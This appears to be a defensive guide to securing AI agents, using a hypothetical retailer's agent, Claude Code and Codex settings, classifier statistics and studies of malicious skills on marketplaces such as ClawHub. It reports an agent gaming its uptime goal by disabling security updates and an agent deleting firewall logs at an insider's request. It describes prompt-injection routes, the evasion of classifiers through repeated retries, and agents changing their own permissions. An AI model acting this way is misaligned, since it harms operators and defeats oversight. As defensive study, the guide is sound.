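| GDPR, Article 32 | Keep personal data secure and test the measures regularly | Organisations that process personal data, including operators | Binding | Ability to demonstrate compliance |
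| Cyber Essentials 3.3 | Install serious fixes within 14 days; run anti-malware software or allow only approved applications | The certified organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Questionnaire that an assessor marks; technical tests at the higher "Plus" level |

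## Protections to build into the agent

Because nobody can yet fully prevent prompt injection, an agent needs protections that limit the damage. An agent that can make any changes should ship with a sandbox, narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, scanning of incoming and outgoing content, logs it cannot alter, rate limits and a way to stop it remotely. None of these is reliable if the agent can switch it off.

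### Why protections must lie outside the agent's control

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates often require a restart, which counts as downtime, so the agent disables them. No attacker is involved. The agencies call this specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal but defeats the goal's purpose.

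In another of their scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent write access across the file systems of its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks who asked for it. Someone with few rights has got a program with many rights to act for them, a pattern security engineers call a confused deputy.

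A system prompt instruction to leave updates and logs alone might have helped in both cases, but the model could have wrongly put its goal or the user's request first. If the agent's account has no permission to change update settings or delete logs, the agent can't do so, whatever the model decides. The agencies therefore advise operators to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

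A rule given to an agent only in conversation can be lost. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent not to publish any code, and a second model that reviews its actions will enforce this. However, the reviewing model rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can disappear when the harness condenses a long history. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee add a deny rule in the settings.

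The settings need protection too, because a command that could edit them could expand its own permissions. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings files and skill directories. Codex keeps its project configuration directory read-only by default.

### Sandbox and network access

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. The harness starts a command inside the sandbox, and the operating system blocks access to any file or connection that the policy doesn't allow. This works even if the command looked harmless and the model didn't predict its effects. The boundary also applies to any programs that the command starts.

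Network restrictions can stop malicious code from sending stolen data to an attacker. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host against a list of allowed ones. The retailer could let its agent reach only the model supplier, the e-mail server and the order server. A malicious script in the PDF-reading skill might still read the files around it, but it could not send them to the attacker's website.

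An agent restricted to a list of allowed hosts might still leak data by e-mail if the e-mail server is on the list. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so data could leak through any allowed host that accepts uploads. OpenAI's similar policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

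Limited coverage is a bigger problem for an agent like the retailer's. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. File tools, local tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run outside it. The retailer's agent works almost entirely through tool servers, so this kind of sandbox would contain very little of what it does. For such cases, Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, which puts everything behind one boundary.

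The main drawback is compatibility. Most database clients cannot connect through Claude Code's proxy, even to an allowed host, and somebody has to maintain the list of hosts. Operators may want to exempt tools that don't work well in the sandbox, but an exempted tool runs with the user's full access. If it also takes instructions from a file that the agent can edit, the agent can use that file to make the tool act outside the sandbox.

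### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. This limits the harm from prompt injection, specification gaming and ordinary mistakes, because the agent cannot use permissions it does not have.

The system that holds the data should check permissions at every request. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that initial decision. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the cached permission to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's order server should therefore check each time whether the key it receives may change that particular order.

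A credential that expires soon is less useful to a thief. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is complete, and issuing keys for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. At the retailer, an identity service could give each instance a key that lasts an hour and covers ordinary address changes. After a person approves a change to a parcel already on the van, the service would issue a single-use key for that order. The agent would then depend on the identity service, and if the service is down for more than an hour, all 400 instances lose access. Permissions that are too narrow also break legitimate tasks, and staff have to find out why.

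An operator can also hide the real credential from the programs that use it. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved hosts. A malicious program gains nothing by copying the placeholder, but it can still misuse the key on those hosts while it runs. This protection is off by default, and until someone configures it, a sandboxed command can read credential files. The cloud version of Codex takes the simpler approach of making secrets available while it prepares the environment and removing them before the agent starts work.

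### Human approval for high-impact actions

An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. The agencies recommend gates for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. A gate can stop an action that every automatic check allowed, if the person reviewing it notices something wrong.

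For the retailer, the approval gate belongs in the order server, where a hijacked agent cannot skip it. The approval screen should show the old and new addresses and the customer's order history, taken directly from the order database. A summary written by the agent would not protect against prompt injection, because a hostile e-mail that hijacked the agent could also distort the summary.

Suppose that 2% of the 20,000 daily address changes are for parcels already on a van. If staff spend one minute approving each of these 400 changes, the work takes nearly seven hours a day. Requiring approval for every change would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people, and would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

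### Scanning content on the way in and out

The agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. In the retailer's agent, text enters through e-mails and attachments, tool replies, tool descriptions, saved notes and skills. The malware scanner should check the files, and the injection filter should check the text. If the filter checks only the original e-mail, it will miss an injection inside an attached PDF, so it should also check the text that the PDF skill extracts. Saved notes are worth scanning again when the agent retrieves them, since a newer filter may catch what an older one missed.

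Output checks examine what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's Claude Code combines input and output checks in its auto mode. One check scans the results of tool calls before the main model reads them, and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent. Then a classifier, the second model mentioned above, reviews the actions that the main model proposes. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and most tool calls, but not tool results. Text from a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, though it can still influence the action under review.

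Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to handle part of a task. Claude Code's classifier reviews the task before a subagent starts, the subagent's actions while it runs, and its report at the end. Without the last check, a subagent that had read a hostile page could pass the page's instructions to the main agent in its report.

Each check adds a delay and, on some plans, a charge. To save time, Claude Code does not send file reads or most edits in the working directory to the classifier. Scanning also produces false alarms, and at the retailer each one makes a genuine customer wait for a member of staff.

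### Logs the agent cannot write to

The retailer needs a log to tell which parcels a hijacked agent redirected, although a log by itself prevents nothing. The agencies advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. In practice, the order server and the harness send their records to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The agent's own keys do not work on that system. With this setup, the patching agent in the firewall scenario would have received an error message and the evidence would have survived.

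The order server's log is more reliable than the agent's account of its work, because the server records what changed regardless of what the model wrote. The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs. For example, if an agent reports one address change and the server recorded eleven, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

Logs of agent activity are large and repetitive, and at the retailer they contain customers' names and addresses. The operator has to pay for storage, restrict who can read the logs and delete them on schedule.

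### Rate limits and a remote stop

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. The retailer's instances each make about 50 address changes a day, so the order server could refuse more than 15 an hour from any one key. A hijacked instance could then redirect at most 15 parcels an hour until someone noticed. But an attack that worked on all 400 instances could still redirect 6,000 an hour, so the server also needs a limit for the whole fleet, perhaps 3,000 an hour. The retailer would have to raise these limits before Christmas, or the server would refuse address changes that real customers had requested.

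Limits on retries are just as useful, because a filter that sometimes misses an attack will probably miss one eventually. If a classifier misses 7% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 77% chance of getting at least one harmful action past it in 20 attempts (1 − 0.93^20), compared with 20% in three. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and goes back to asking the user. When nobody is there to ask, it refuses the action but lets the run continue, so an unattended agent needs its own rule for stopping.

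A remote stop lets the operator halt agents without needing access to the machines they run on. It should cut off something the agent needs but does not control. The retailer can cancel an instance's key at the order and e-mail servers, and the instance then can't change anything, even if its harness ignores a shutdown command. If each instance has its own key, staff can stop a single agent or the whole fleet.

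Changing a setting is a weaker way to stop an agent. For example, administrators of Claude Code can set a minimum version, but Anthropic notes that this only keeps an outdated version from starting and does not end a session already running.

Stopping the agent abruptly may leave an address changed and the customer uninformed, so the retailer needs a list of unfinished tasks for staff to complete. The retailer should also restrict who can stop the agent, because an intruder could shut down customer service that way. A practice run every few months would show whether the stop mechanism still works.

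### Failing closed when protections are out of date

A protection fails open if the agent carries on without it and fails closed if the agent stops or loses some of its powers. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. They also recommend graceful degradation, which means keeping some functions when others fail.

The retailer could combine these ideas in one rule that counts the age of its injection filter and malware definitions from the last time the machine confirmed it had the supplier's newest version of each.

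- **Up to 24 hours:** the agent works normally, and staff receive an alert after six hours.
- **From 24 to 72 hours:** the agent loses write access. It can look up orders and draft replies, but staff send the e-mails and make the changes.
- **After 72 hours:** the agent stops, and incoming e-mail goes to staff.

Sending e-mail counts as write access because a hijacked agent could otherwise look up other customers' addresses and e-mail them to the attacker. The identity service applies the rule when it renews the hourly keys, so the agent cannot override it. If the machine's report is missing or too old, the service issues a read-only key or no key at all. The service must also be able to verify the report.

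If the rule ever affected the whole fleet, staff would need about 670 hours to handle one day's 20,000 changes at two minutes each. On an ordinary day, the exposure would be much smaller. If four hostile e-mails arrive each day and the old filter misses one in ten that a new filter would catch, the delay would lead to one extra redirected parcel every two or three days.

That comparison leaves out the kind of attack the rule is meant to prevent. Once attackers find wording that gets past an old filter, they can send it to every instance that has not been updated, and the retailer could lose thousands of parcels in an afternoon. Failing open would also help an attacker who blocks the updates, because the agent would keep running without the newer protection. Under the retailer's rule, that attacker can only interrupt the service. For a company that delivers parcels, a day of delays is usually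 easier to repair than thousands of thefts and leaked addresses.

The retailer can limit the disruption by making full stops rare. A second source for updates would help, and the early alert gives staff 18 hours to fix a fault before customers notice. If only six machines fall behind, the other 394 can take over their work. The retailer might also let a named manager extend the limit once, by 12 hours, with the reason recorded in the log.

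### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

The two coding agents considered here start with different protections. Codex relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a user's own computer start without network access and can write only to the active workspace, which includes temporary directories. Codex asks a person for approval before going beyond those limits. By default, its web search uses a stored index of pages, which reduces exposure to hostile text on live sites.

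Claude Code relies first on its auto mode classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and later versions make it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on nearly all accounts. Among other things, the classifier blocks mass deletions, commands that disable a safety check and changes to the agent's own session records. The operating-system sandbox is off by default.

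| Protection | At installation | What a user can change | What an administrator can lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: classifier review | On for most interactive sessions | Return to manual approval, or bypass nearly all checks | Disable auto mode or bypass mode; impose deny rules |
| Claude Code: sandbox | Off | Turn it on or off | Require it and refuse to start without it |
| Codex: sandbox | On | Remove it with one option | Restrict the permitted sandbox modes |
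| Codex: network access for commands | Off | Turn it on | Require a sandbox and set allowed and denied domains |
| Codex: approval for leaving the sandbox | On, decided by the user | Turn prompts off or use an automatic reviewer | Restrict the approval policies and choose the reviewer |
| Codex: export of activity logs | Off | Turn it on | Set a central default |

A central default usually gives weaker protection than a setting users cannot change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change, though only until the next start. For example, setting only a default for network access does not stop users from changing it. The sandbox mode and the approval policy are exceptions, because Codex treats their values in the managed defaults file as requirements.

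Rules set centrally may still leave gaps. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that nobody can undo a deny rule set by administrators, but that users can widen some of the sandbox's rules on reading files. Anthropic provides a separate setting to lock those rules, but an administrator has to know about it and switch it on.

When a protection fails, Claude Code and Codex sometimes block the action and sometimes continue without the protection. Claude Code denies an action if its classifier returns no verdict, and Codex does the same if its automatic reviewer fails or times out. But if a missing component prevents Claude Code's sandbox from starting, commands run outside the sandbox unless a stricter setting is on. Codex fetches some company requirements from OpenAI's servers, and if it can neither reach the servers nor find a valid stored copy, it continues without those requirements.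 Codex also reads requirements from a file on the machine, so an administrator who needs them to apply even then should also put them in that file.

### When approval becomes an automatic click

The usual objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but an experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence.

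A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approving prompts becomes a habit.

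The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and its announcement gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The result is still a reason not to rely on frequent prompts, because even a much more careful group could miss most of the dangerous commands.

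Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

One remedy is to ask for permission less often, which the harness can do if a sandbox already limits what a command can reach. Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

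Another protection is to have a second model decide whether the agent may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent reviews these requests instead of the user. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for it. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, and in tests it caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of prompt injections. Interruptions to the user fell roughly 200-fold. *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it would miss the agent ruining files inside its own workspace.

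Anthropic has published several other measurements of auto mode:

- **Real sessions.** Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.
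- **Deliberate attacks.** Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.
- **Prompt injection.** Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review.

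Only 0.09% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with their permission checks bypassed, so the test shows little about auto mode itself. The effect of automatic review is easier to see in Codex, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with review. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

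Automatic review is probably better than a tired person at catching routine dangers, but it still misses some. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people pay attention when a question is rare and substantial, though plans may just give them more to disagree with.

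This suggests that the retailer should let software handle the 19,600 routine address changes and have staff review only the 400 for parcels already on a van. Staff could still fall into approving 400 prompts a day out of habit, so the company should measure whether they still read them. It could add five fake harmful requests to the queue each day, with the order server set to reject them whatever the staff decide. If staff had approved 70 of the 100 fakes after 20 working days, the approval step would be giving little protection, and the retailer would do better to stop the agent from changing addresses after dispatch.

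## Malware definitions for the files and skills an agent installs

The order server can hold a risky address change until a person approves it, but it cannot control what a skill does on the machine where the agent runs. A skill has whatever access the agent has. The retailer should therefore check its two public skills before installing them and keep checking them afterwards. Part of that work relies on malware definitions, which antivirus companies developed for programs, but a skill may not contain a program.

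### What counts as malware

NIST's glossary collects definitions of malware from many US government publications. One of the most common defines it as a program that somebody plants on a computer, usually in secret, to damage the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the victim's data or software. Others refer to "software or firmware" instead of a program. Nearly all require code of some kind, and most mention intent.

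Suppose the retailer's translation skill contains a script that copies the agent's keys and sends them to the skill's author. The script is malware under any of the definitions, because it is a program and its author meant it to steal them.

If the skill contains only text telling the agent to download and run that same script, the definition covers the script but, at least on a literal reading, not the text that led to the theft. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, avoid this gap by classifying skills by what they do. They call a skill malicious if, for example, it steals credentials, sends out data without permission or manipulates the agent, and if the way it is built points to deliberate abuse. Of the 632 vulnerabilities they labelled in 157 confirmed malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions, and only 8.5% were in executable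 code. A scanner that examined only programs would therefore have skipped most of them.

A skill that leaks keys by accident is not malware, because nobody intended the leak, but an attacker who finds a key in a log can use it as easily as one stolen by malware. The Hacker News reports an analysis of 3,984 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, in which 283 (7.1%) exposed credentials in plain text through the model's context and output logs.

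The hardest case is a harmless skill that loads some of its content from the internet. It can pass an inspection and later do damage without any change to the installed files. If the author planned the switch, the skill arguably met NIST's definition from the start, though nobody could have seen it in the files. If an outsider took over the website, the author did nothing malicious, and only the new content is malware. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 marketplace skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories that attackers could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this.

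The retailer should block all four skills, because each can expose the retailer's keys. Intent matters much less to the retailer than to a marketplace deciding whether to ban an author or to police deciding whether to investigate. The retailer should consider it only when deciding how to respond. A careless leak calls for new keys and a message to the author, but if the theft was deliberate, someone may already be using the keys.

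### How a scanner recognises malware

Scanners use four main methods, which fail in different ways.

**File hashes** are the simplest malware definitions. The scanner computes a file's hash and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malicious files. This is fast and causes almost no false alarms, but it recognises only exact copies. According to The Hacker News, the security company Bitdefender found that attackers often clone malicious skills and republish them under slightly different names. Suppliers add the hashes of newly discovered samples to the list, which scanners download or query online.

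**Pattern rules** describe features that malicious files share, such as a script that reads the places where keys are usually stored and then contacts an unfamiliar address. One rule can catch many variants. Liu and colleagues wrote 14 such patterns and used a language model to help find the ones that appear in written instructions. The patterns matched 4,287 of 98,380 skills, but further checks confirmed only 157 as malicious, about one in 27. Many legitimate skills behave the same way as malicious ones, such as a backup tool that reads files and sends them elsewhere. Suppliers distribute new rules as updates, as they do new hashes.

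**A sandbox test** runs the skill on an isolated machine and records what it does. Liu and colleagues gave each of the 4,287 candidates fake keys, ran it several times for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers then reviewed each one by hand. This method can reveal what code does even if nobody has seen it before, but it misses anything that does not happen during the test. When the researchers later re-examined 413 candidates that the process had not confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, and 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. Sandbox updates add new rules about suspicious behaviour and new lists of malicious addresses.

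**A language model** can read the whole package, including the instructions, and summarise what it would do. It is the only one of the four that can reliably interpret an unfamiliar sentence telling the agent to download something. However, its verdict depends on the model and the prompt, and a large package may not fit into the model's context. Holzbauer and colleagues had to extract the relevant parts of each skill first for this reason. The model also cannot judge remote content that the author has not written yet. A newer model or a revised prompt takes the place of new definitions, and either can change the verdict on an unchanged skill.

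New definitions catch malware that is already installed only if somebody scans the files again. If a supplier adds a stealer's hash on Tuesday, a copy that the retailer installed on Monday will keep running until the next scan.

### ClawHub in early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, warned that running OpenClaw without a sandbox puts essentially the user's entire system at risk. Most users get skills for the agent from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

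In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these listed a fake prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. Most of the malicious skills were therefore close to the plain-text case above, with the malware stored somewhere else.

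By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. The new finds included fake security scanners and PDF tools, which are one of the two kinds of public skill that the retailer uses.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub, as *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 9 February. OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

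1. ClawHub packs the skill's files, together with details of the publisher and version, into a ZIP archive. It always does this in the same way, so identical contents produce the same hash.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already reviewed that package with its language model, ClawHub receives the verdict immediately.
3. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the whole package. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, starts with SKILL.md and goes on to any scripts and other files it refers to. It reports whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data or contains instructions that could make the agent act unsafely.
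4. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically. It puts a warning on a suspicious skill but leaves it available, and it blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. ClawHub scans all active skills again every day, in case a clean skill has become malicious.

The scan runs in the background after an author publishes a skill, so an operator should check that the skill has a verdict before installing it. If the verdict is "suspicious", the operator has to decide whether to install the skill, because ClawHub shows a warning but leaves the choice to users.

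In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning partnership "not a silver bullet" and warned that malicious instructions in ordinary language would not trigger a virus signature. It also expected false alarms and gave publishers an email address for contesting them. Skill scanning did not address flaws in the OpenClaw program itself, which need patches.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the scanning had begun. These cases show that the scan can miss malicious skills, but not how often it does. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. ClawHub had meanwhile added its own reviewer, ClawScan, and in June it announced that it would also use a tool from NVIDIA.

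### How many skills are malicious

Published figures range from well under 1% to more than 40%, mainly because they count different things. Some count skills that researchers have confirmed as malicious. Others count scanner warnings, or skills that are merely insecure or have powerful capabilities.

Liu and colleagues used a strict definition that excluded careless skills, and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. They collected the skills in January 2026 from two registries that mostly index GitHub, not from ClawHub, and they treat their count as a lower bound. Registry maintainers removed all 157. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 skills in the Wild-Skills-150K collection. Two researchers examined each one and confirmed 400 as malicious. Those 400 came from all seven registries in the collection, including several that already scan their skills.

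Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured malicious intent separately from what a skill can do. They examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026, excluding the most popular and the unused ones. About one in 20 was judged suspicious or malicious, but seven in ten had at least one risky capability, such as running shell commands, writing files or reading credentials. The retailer's PDF skill, for example, has to read files to work. A high capability count is a reason to limit what a skill can access, but it doesn't mean that its author had malicious intent.

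*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset, compiled on 31 May 2026, that includes ClawHub's own verdicts. Of 67,453 skills, ClawHub had judged 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Nearly all of these verdicts came from a language model, and no human reviewers have validated the set as a whole. Koc, Rivera and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own tools, though the results don't make those tools look good.

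| Source | Sample | Method | Malicious | Insecure, risky or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Company audit | 341 (11.9%) | Not counted |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | Continued scanning | 824 (under 8%) | Not counted |
| Analysis reported by The Hacker News | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Security analysis | Not part of this count | 283 (7.1%) exposed credentials |
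| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, two registries | Pattern rules, sandbox, manual review | 157 (0.16%) | Excluded |
| *MalSkills* | Wild-Skills-150K, seven registries | Automated scanner, manual review | 400 confirmed | Not counted |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills, three marketplaces and GitHub | Search for working credentials | Not part of this count | 12 working credentials |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills | Automated verdict | 206 (0.3%) | 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious |
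| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills, two marketplaces | Model review, sandbox | About 5% suspicious or malicious | About 70% had a risky capability |

A few large campaigns account for many of the known malicious skills. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their confirmed cases to a single actor, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories relied on a fake prerequisite. The number of malicious skills can therefore drop sharply when a marketplace removes one campaign. A scanner tuned to detect fake prerequisites would do very well on past samples but could still miss most other kinds of attack.

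### Disagreement between scanners

Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills on the marketplaces ClawHub and Skills.sh, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

The researchers suspected that many of these flags were false alarms, because scanners usually examine a skill without the project it belongs to. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, they compared the skill with the code and documentation around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This supports their suspicion. However, an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project, and the researchers checked only 18 repositories by hand.

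Scanners also disagree because they examine different things. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses, which are good at finding known malware in files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that could make an agent dangerous. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the skills ClawHub judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%.

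No simple way of combining the scanners' results works well. If the retailer rejected every skill flagged by VirusTotal, SkillSpector or ClawHub's rule-based static analysis, it would reject 52.8% of the marketplace's skills. It would still accept 50 of the 206 malicious skills, which ClawHub had judged malicious on other evidence, such as where they came from. If it rejected only the skills that all three had flagged, it would block just 468 and accept nearly the whole marketplace.

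*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. A language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal had all checked 61,990 skills, and their results differed on 23,702 of them. Two annotators then labelled 180 skills drawn from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' results. The table gives estimates for that pool.

| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | False alarm rate |
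|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still had a problem that deserved a person's attention. That category is broader than malware, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to VirusTotal. Pandey and colleagues looked only for malicious intent that their own process had missed. They read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the process had judged benign and found no malicious ones, so the miss rate among such skills is probably no more than about 2.1%. The two results are compatible, since a clean scan makes malware unlikely but a careful reader may still find good reasons to reject the skill.

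Malware is rare enough that even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. If 16 out of 10,000 skills are malicious, as in the data of Liu and colleagues, a scanner with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 500 harmless ones. Even if it also catches all 16, about 97% of its flags will be wrong. A flagged skill should therefore stay off the machine until someone has reviewed it.

### What faster rescans would change

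If a skill is scanned once a day and users install it 50 times an hour, a malicious change made just after a scan can reach up to 1,200 installations (24 × 50) before the next scan. If the change comes at a random time, the average is 600. Hourly scans reduce the maximum to 50 and the average to 25.

Reviewing every skill on the ClawHub marketplace would cost about $630 a day if done daily and about $15,000 a day if done hourly. This estimate uses the marketplace's June 2026 total of 65,175 skills and the price Holzbauer and colleagues paid for each model review of a skill and its project, which was just under one cent without caching. ClawHub could save most of this by comparing hashes and reviewing only packages that have changed. However, hashes don't reveal changes in remote content, so skills that load such content would need a full check every time. ClawHub could scan those skills and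 the fastest-growing ones hourly, and the rest daily.

Scanning more often helps only if the scanner can detect the problem. ClawHub already scans skills when their authors publish them, so a malicious new version would normally reach users only if that scan had missed it. Hourly rescans with the same definitions and model would probably miss it again. They become useful once the supplier releases a new hash or rule, or when a website that a skill depends on starts to serve known malware.

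An operator can further protect itself by controlling what it installs. *SoK* (2026), a paper on agent skills, recommends pinning for this reason. Pinning means staying on one chosen version instead of always taking the latest. If the retailer's 400 instances fetched the newest PDF skill every night, one malicious update could reach all of them by morning, but none would install it if they were pinned to an earlier version. An approved list goes further by limiting instances to skills and versions that someone at the retailer has checked.

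| Measure | A malicious new version appears | Remote content becomes malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rescan by the marketplace | Up to 1,200 installations before the next scan | Up to 1,200 new installations, plus every existing one that loads the content |
| Hourly rescan by the marketplace | Up to 50 installations | Up to 50 new installations, plus every existing one that loads the content |
| Pinned version | None at operators that pinned an earlier version | No protection |
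| Approved list with saved copies | None until someone approves the new version | None for unlisted skills; listed skills remain exposed |

Pinning also keeps out fixes, so someone has to review new versions regularly. Many skills have no version to pin. According to *Skill Constellations* (2026), half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies of another file, and this supply chain has no channel for delivering fixes. When a skill has no version, the retailer can save its own copy and use that copy's hash as the version number.

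Neither measure stops remote content from changing. The simplest solution is to reject skills that load instructions or code while running. If the retailer needs such a skill, it can store a reviewed copy of the content on its own server and block the original address.

### A routine for the operator

The retailer should install skills only from an internal store of approved copies. When it looks for new skills, it should prefer marketplaces that host the files themselves over those that only link to GitHub, because someone else can take over an abandoned repository.

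Popularity is a poor guide to safety. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment. On Skills.sh, scanners flagged 21% of skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, compared with 19% overall.

A skill author's list of permissions is also an unreliable guide to what the skill can do. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any tools, and that 59% of those declarations understated what the files could do. In at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it names and doesn't restrict the skill.

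Before installation, the retailer should scan the whole package with an antivirus engine, pattern rules and a language model, and then run it in a sandbox with fake keys. Someone should also read it, as Unit 42 advises. This is manageable for two public skills, because the median SKILL.md among skills ClawHub judged clean had 3,955 characters, which takes a few minutes to read, though scripts take longer. If a scanner returns no result, the retailer should treat the skill as unknown and delay installing it, as Xiong and Zhang recommend to marketplaces. In the ClawHub dataset, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and another 233 had an outdated one.

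The reviewer then enters the skill's hash in the register. Files from customers also need a scan before the PDF skill opens them. The injection filter handles any hostile text inside them.

The retailer already compares hashes with its register every night. It could do this hourly for skills, because checking six small folders on each of 400 machines takes little time and any unexpected change is a warning sign. A full scan should run every day and whenever new definitions arrive.

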